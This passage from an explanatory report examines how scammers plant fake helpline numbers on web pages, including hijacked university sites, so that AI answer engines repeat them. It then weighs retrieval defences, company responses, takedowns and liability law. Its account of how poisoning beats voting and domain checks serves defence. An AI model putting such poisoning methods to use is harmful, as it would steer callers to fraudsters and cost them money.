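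A majority vote would choose the scam number by six to four. ReliabilityRAG would make things worse if it treated the two numbers as contradictory, because the largest consistent group would be the six scam pages and it would discard all four genuine ones, including the airline's own. Rankings wouldn't help, because ReliabilityRAG uses them only to break ties. RobustRAG's published settings keep any keyword found in at least two of ten answers, so both numbers would survive and the model would have to choose between them.

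An engine could count the six scam pages as a single source, since one group probably wrote them all. But the airport, the travel guide and the forum probably copied the airline's number, so the genuine pages would also count as one source and the vote would be tied.

**Domain authority.** Suppose the airline's site and the university sites are worth w points each and every other page is worth 1. The totals are:

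true number = w + 3

scam number = 2w + 4

The scam number wins for any positive w. Raising w from 1 to 5 increases its share of the points from 60% to 64%, because two respected sites host the scam number and only one hosts the true number. If the universities deleted the PDFs, the scam number would have only 4 points and the true number would win for any w above 1. Domain authority can therefore be effective against ordinary spam but fail once scammers get onto respected sites.

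**Verified domain only.** The engine accepts contact details only from a domain it has confirmed belongs to the company. It rejects nine of the ten pages, and the remaining one gives the true number. The result would be the same with 600 scam pages.

No study described here tested this last rule, so the case for it rests on reasoning. The rule also depends on the engine having the right domain beforehand, because an engine that picked the domain from the same search results could choose a clone of the official site. If the airline's contact page isn't among the ten results, the engine has to fetch it separately or leave the number out.

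### A company with no phone line

If the company offers help only by chat, as Swiggy does, the same six pages still contain a scam number, but the other four, including the company's help page, contain no number.

| Rule | Airline with a phone line | Company without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | Scam number, 6 to 4 | Scam number, 6 to 0 |
| Domain authority, with w = 3 | Scam number, 10 to 6 | Scam number, 10 to 0 |
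| Verified domain only | True number | No number |

The false answer looks better supported when the company has no phone line. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG both set aside passages that the model can't use to answer the question, so the four honest pages aren't counted. If the help page stated that the company has no phone line, it might count as one vote against six.

This is why data voids are so difficult for any method based on agreement. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable answer is possible only when useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones, and note that otherwise even a person relying only on those passages couldn't answer accurately. When there are no useful honest passages, a single planted page is enough to outnumber them.

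The right answer also depends on the kind of data void. If a company has no phone line, the engine should say so and link to the company's chat. If an airline publishes no number for lost property at one airport, its general number may be the best substitute. If a closed retailer has no official site left, the engine has no verified domain to check and should give no number, even if many pages list one.

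That requires the engine to leave a gap in its answer, which the products in Seer Interactive's phone number audit seldom did. The model also must not fill the gap from the pages that the rule excluded.

### What a verified-domain rule costs

Many honest businesses don't have a domain to verify. A locksmith or a family restaurant may have only a directory entry or a Facebook page, and the rule would remove its number from every answer. Customers would then hear about larger competitors only because they have websites. Google's stricter check on San Diego plumbers may already have hidden some honest businesses in a similar way.

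Large companies would lose some genuine phone numbers too. As Seer acknowledges, a number missing from a company's customer service pages may still reach the right company.

A sensible compromise might be to apply the strict rule only to companies whose domain the engine has confirmed. For a small firm without a confirmed domain, the engine could give the phone number, name the source and warn that the number is unverified. This would keep a small locksmith in business but leave its customers less protected, in a trade that attracts many fake listings.

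The rule fails if someone hacks the official site. If an attacker changed the number on the airline's contact page, the engine would give the scam number to everyone who asked, even if the nine other pages all had the right one. A majority vote would have selected the right number.

An attacker may be able to plant a false number without changing the contact page, because many companies run customer forums or accept file uploads on their own domains. A comment planted there would pass a rule that checks only the domain, so the engine should accept numbers only from pages whose content the company itself controls, such as its contact page. A scammer could also buy a domain that a company has let lapse while the engine still lists it as verified.

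An engine could also withhold the number whenever the other pages give a different one from the official site. But scammers could then suppress the airline's true number by planting false pages, and in the ten-page example six would be enough. A customer left without a number might search elsewhere and find the scam.

Comparing the contact page with its own earlier versions seems safer. If a number has been there for two years and changes overnight, the engine could hold back the new one until the company confirms it. Outsiders can't trigger that check by publishing more pages. The drawback is a delay whenever a company really changes its number.

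## How search companies, website owners and authorities have responded

In *Fighting Scams on Search* (2025), a short report on its anti-scam work, Google tells users that a customer service number has only one official source and that some businesses have no number at all. This advice is similar to a verified-domain rule for answer engines, but the report does not commit AI Overviews to that standard.

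### What the AI companies say they do

Google's spam policy bans sites that pretend to offer a company's official support or list fake contact details for it. Google looks for violations with automated systems and some human review, and may rank offending pages lower or remove them. In May 2026 it clarified that the policy also covers AI Overviews and AI Mode. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) points out that this added no new rules and that enforcement can lag well behind a ban. Google introduced its rule against borrowing another site's reputation in March 2024, began enforcing it by hand that May, and was still developing automated detection in 2025.

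The spam policy also helps explain why scammers like university websites. Google generally presumes that a new page matches the quality of the other pages on its domain, so a PDF that a stranger has just uploaded may initially benefit from the university's reputation. Human reviewers can act against part of a site that exploits this presumption, but Google says such reviews are rare.

Google told The Washington Post that it had also taken action against certain scam phone numbers, Android Authority reports. It restricts advertisements from third-party tech support firms worldwide, according to Google's *A new way we’re helping others track frauds and scams online*. That restriction does not apply to planted pages, and scammers seem to have moved into Bing's ordinary search results after Bing banned such advertisements in 2016.

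Google told WIRED that its protections were "highly effective" at keeping scams out of AI Overviews, but gave no figure. A similar statement in JikGuard's *Scammers have infiltrated Google's AI responses* refers to "strong protections and policies". The nearest thing to evidence is a claim from May 2025 in *How we’re using AI to combat the latest scams* (Bawa and Parakh, 2025) that Google had reduced scams impersonating airline customer service by more than 80% in Search. Google's report of the same month describes this as a fall in "scam attacks on airline-related searches", which could mean pages, appearances in results or something else. Neither document gives a starting level or mentions AI Overviews. Aurascape published its findings on fake Emirates and British Airways phone numbers seven months later.

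The report also gives two different figures for the number of scam results Google blocks each day, "billions" and "hundreds of millions", perhaps because the first includes pages that are merely suspicious. According to the report, Search is 99% spam-free, but the spam rate for particular questions can be much higher than the average, as it was for locksmiths on Google Maps.

The other companies have published less directly about phone numbers. OpenAI commented on the fake cruise helpline and Perplexity on Podqi's audit of fake shops, but neither company mentioned a safeguard for phone numbers in its reported comments. Microsoft's guidelines for site owners forbid text meant to inject instructions into Bing's language models, but a false phone number contains no instruction. Google and Bing indicated in February 2026 that keeping separate pages for AI crawlers counts as cloaking, according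 to PPC Land.

An engine could also take phone numbers from a checked database instead of web pages. An expert quoted in Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) says Google already has better sources for such questions in Maps and the Knowledge Graph, its store of facts about companies and other subjects. This would probably help with a large airline, but less with locksmiths, given the fake listings on Maps. Seer Interactive also notes that Google's business listings tend to show a corporate number, which may not be the customer service line.

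Warnings to users are the weakest of these measures. Consumer NZ's *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit* describes an AI Overview that confirmed a scammer's email address as a genuine Google sender, with the caution about AI answers in small print at the bottom. Google also advises people to watch for odd formatting and emoji. This is reasonable advice for web pages, and the Dark Sourcery scammers do write their numbers with emoji, but an answer engine can tidy up the number before the user sees it.

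### The Dark Sourcery dispute

Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, the researchers behind Dark Sourcery, took their findings to Google, OpenAI and some of the companies that scammers were impersonating. Globes reports the researchers' account of what happened next.

Google replied that misleading AI output was "out of scope" for its Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays outsiders who find security flaws. It took the same position when it launched a separate reward programme for AI in October 2025, with payments of up to $20,000, saying that such a programme was the wrong format for problems with content. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* explains that Google wants people to report content problems through the feedback tools in its products, with details of the model and the context.

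There is a decent case for not paying bounties for false answers. Bounties work best when a researcher can show engineers a specific flaw that they can patch. If Google paid for false answers, anyone could publish a false page, ask Google about it and claim a reward. Thomas Germain's hot-dog article took less than a day to work.

But the exclusion fits this problem badly. An earlier version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* ruled out false or misleading content that users generate in their "own session". That makes sense when someone coaxes a chatbot into a silly answer. A scammer who plants a helpline number changes the answers that other people get, and those people lose money. A feedback button that handles one answer at a time is also a poor way to report attacks on 374 brands.

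Globes's headline says the tech giants "deny liability", which goes further than the replies it describes. Google declined to treat the report as a security bug, but its spam policy still bans the pages. Globes doesn't report whether Google's spam team acted on them.

OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because a model's responses vary from one query to the next. OpenAI's (2026) Safety Bug Bounty rules require an attack that hijacks an AI agent to work at least 50% of the time. A false phone number doesn't hijack an agent, so that threshold may not have applied. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* summarises the general requirement as "consistently reproducible". Another clause lets OpenAI consider, case by case, any flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a definite fix. Globes doesn't report which standard OpenAI used.

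OpenAI has a point about varying answers. A screenshot may show an unusually bad answer that depended on one user's location or saved memories, and anyone can edit an image. Engineers also need to reproduce a fault to check whether they have fixed it.

The researchers say they supplied documented evidence of active scams, which doesn't depend on what ChatGPT answers on a particular day. OpenAI could have checked the planted pages and called the numbers. Requiring a result to appear half the time is also a poor test for this kind of harm, because a fake bank helpline that appeared in one answer out of 20 would fail the test but still reach many people.

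Repeated sampling could settle most of this, because a rate can be reproducible even when a single answer isn't. Suppose the researchers ask one question 200 times, each time in a new session with the same settings, and get the scam number ten times. Their estimate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9%. OpenAI then runs the same 200 questions. If the true rate is still 5% and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no scam number at all is:

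0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

A result of zero would be good evidence that something had changed, for example that a page had been removed. If both sides also saved the citations, they could see which planted pages the engine was using.

This test is harder for outsiders to run on Google. Its spam policy forbids automated queries without express permission, so researchers testing AI Overviews must enter queries by hand, get Google's consent or break its rules. Google could run the test itself and publish the results.

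Most of the impersonated companies that replied said that nobody had breached their systems, so the problem was neither within their power to fix nor their responsibility. An airline can't delete a PDF from a university's server, but it knows its own phone number, so it is best placed to identify a false one.

### Taking down pages and numbers

Owners of hijacked sites may not know that their sites host scam files. In *Dial F for Fraud*, Graphika, which investigates online manipulation, describes scam PDFs on compromised WordPress subdomains, including those of government and educational bodies. An administrator can look for these files by using a search engine to search the site's domain for airline and bank names alongside "customer service". Graphika also found AI search features giving scam phone numbers to people who wanted to report a fraud.

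Stivala and colleagues' warnings to site owners showed that deleting the files is not enough. The owner also has to fix the weakness that let the scammer upload them. If the site needs to accept public uploads, it can mark them so that search engines don't index them, which removes most of their value to a scammer while still allowing legitimate uploads. After a clean-up, the owner can ask search engines to drop the old address and Archive.org to remove its copies.

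Review sites and forums can't hide everything from search engines, because many of their readers arrive through search. They can convert unusual digits to ordinary ones, search all posts for a reported number and hold back posts from new accounts that put a phone number beside a famous brand. These checks would also catch some honest posts, including those from customers trying to share a genuine number.

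Companies have the most control over their own contact pages. Seer Interactive suggests publishing the number on a clear customer service page, but warns that listing several numbers for different purposes may confuse the engines. A company without a helpline should say so on that page. Keeping old numbers working also helps, since Marcia Hannon turned to Google partly because a number no longer worked.

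Disconnecting the scammers' phone number may work better than removing the pages that list it, as Miramirkhani and colleagues argued about tech support scams. If a telephone provider disconnects the number, every copy of it becomes useless at once, including those on archived pages. Scammers can get new numbers, but then they have to plant them all over again.

In Security Boulevard's article, David Brumley of the security company Bugcrowd is more pessimistic about removal because AI "can't unlearn bad data". That worry is fair for training data but less so for numbers that an engine fetches from the web, where the harder part is keeping up with new posts.

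### Who is liable

The law is clearest about the scammers themselves. Since April 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has prohibited anyone from posing as a business or falsely claiming to be affiliated with one. The commission can go to federal court to seek refunds for victims and civil penalties. The rule plainly covers a fake airline helpline, but the commission still has to find the people running the call centre, who may be abroad. The original rule doesn't make a search company responsible for repeating the helpline's number.

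US authorities have brought at least one case involving poisoned AI answers, though it did not involve a helpline. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports the FBI's allegation that an Oregon man used poisoned answers to pose as an NFL player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women.

In the US, Section 230, a 1996 law, largely determines whether a victim could sue the AI company. It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, but it doesn't protect content the service helped create. An AI Overview has features of both kinds of content. Google could argue that the scammer supplied the false number and the software only passed it on. The victim could answer that Google's model wrote the sentence, chose one number over the others and perhaps added the word "official". The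 victim's argument seems stronger when none of the fetched pages contain that word.

No known court ruling decides whether Section 230 applies when an AI answer gives a scam number. *Bouck Could Make It Easier to Sue Tech Companies* (Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, 2026) discusses a related question about the generative AI tools that platforms offer to advertisers. Even if Section 230 didn't apply, the victim would need a legal claim, such as negligence, and proof that the AI's answer led to the loss.

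The current US lawsuits over false AI answers concern defamation. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, is suing Google over AI Overviews that allegedly called him a convicted murderer serving a life sentence. Google argued that the overviews were not statements of fact and pointed to its disclaimer that AI may make mistakes. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed, finding that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared at all. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene says that he first complained in May 2025 and that the false claims continued until September 2026. His allegations have not been proved, and as a limited public figure he must show that Google knew the claims about him were false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

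An airline that reported a fake number and kept finding it in AI answers could build a similar record showing that it had notified the company. Its legal claim would be different, because a wrong phone number costs the caller money but doesn't necessarily harm anyone's reputation. Claims Journal (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Delaware judge left the new questions about AI undecided in another defamation case against Google, brought by a plaintiff named Starbuck.

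In June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich ruled that AI Overviews, which had falsely linked two publishers to scams, are Google's own statements. German law had treated ordinary search engines as merely making other people's content findable. The court said that Google's system had produced new statements, and that users' ability to check the links didn't excuse those statements. It issued a temporary injunction, and Google plans to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

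That reasoning only partly applies to a planted helpline number. The claims about the publishers did not appear in the search results, so Google could have caught the error by comparing its answer with its sources. The same comparison would not catch a planted number, because the sources contain it. The court also worried that people harmed by an overview would otherwise have nobody to sue. A scam victim can in theory sue the scammer, but that is little help if the scammer has vanished.

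EU and UK law also impose duties that apply even if no victim sues. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, hosting services must let people report illegal content, and they can lose their protection from liability if they know about it and fail to act promptly. The largest search engines, including Google Search and Bing, must assess and reduce the risk of spreading illegal content. The UK's Online Safety Act requires search services to reduce the risk that users encounter illegal content, including fraud. Ofcom, which enforces the act, said in November 2024 that AI tools that search several websites can count as search services. Neither law entitles a victim to a refund merely because an answer was wrong.

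No regulator is known to have penalised an AI company over a scam phone number in an answer. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents lists the fake numbers that Google and ChatGPT gave, but the entry, *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud*, is AI-generated and doesn't represent the OECD's view. It also attributes the fake numbers to prompt injection, although the known helpline campaigns relied mostly on plain false statements.

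For now, the caller or the caller's bank usually bears the loss. Couch-Friedman writes that banks and card companies sometimes cover it because a long investigation would cost more. A customer who gets the money back has little reason to sue, which may be partly why the question has not reached a court.
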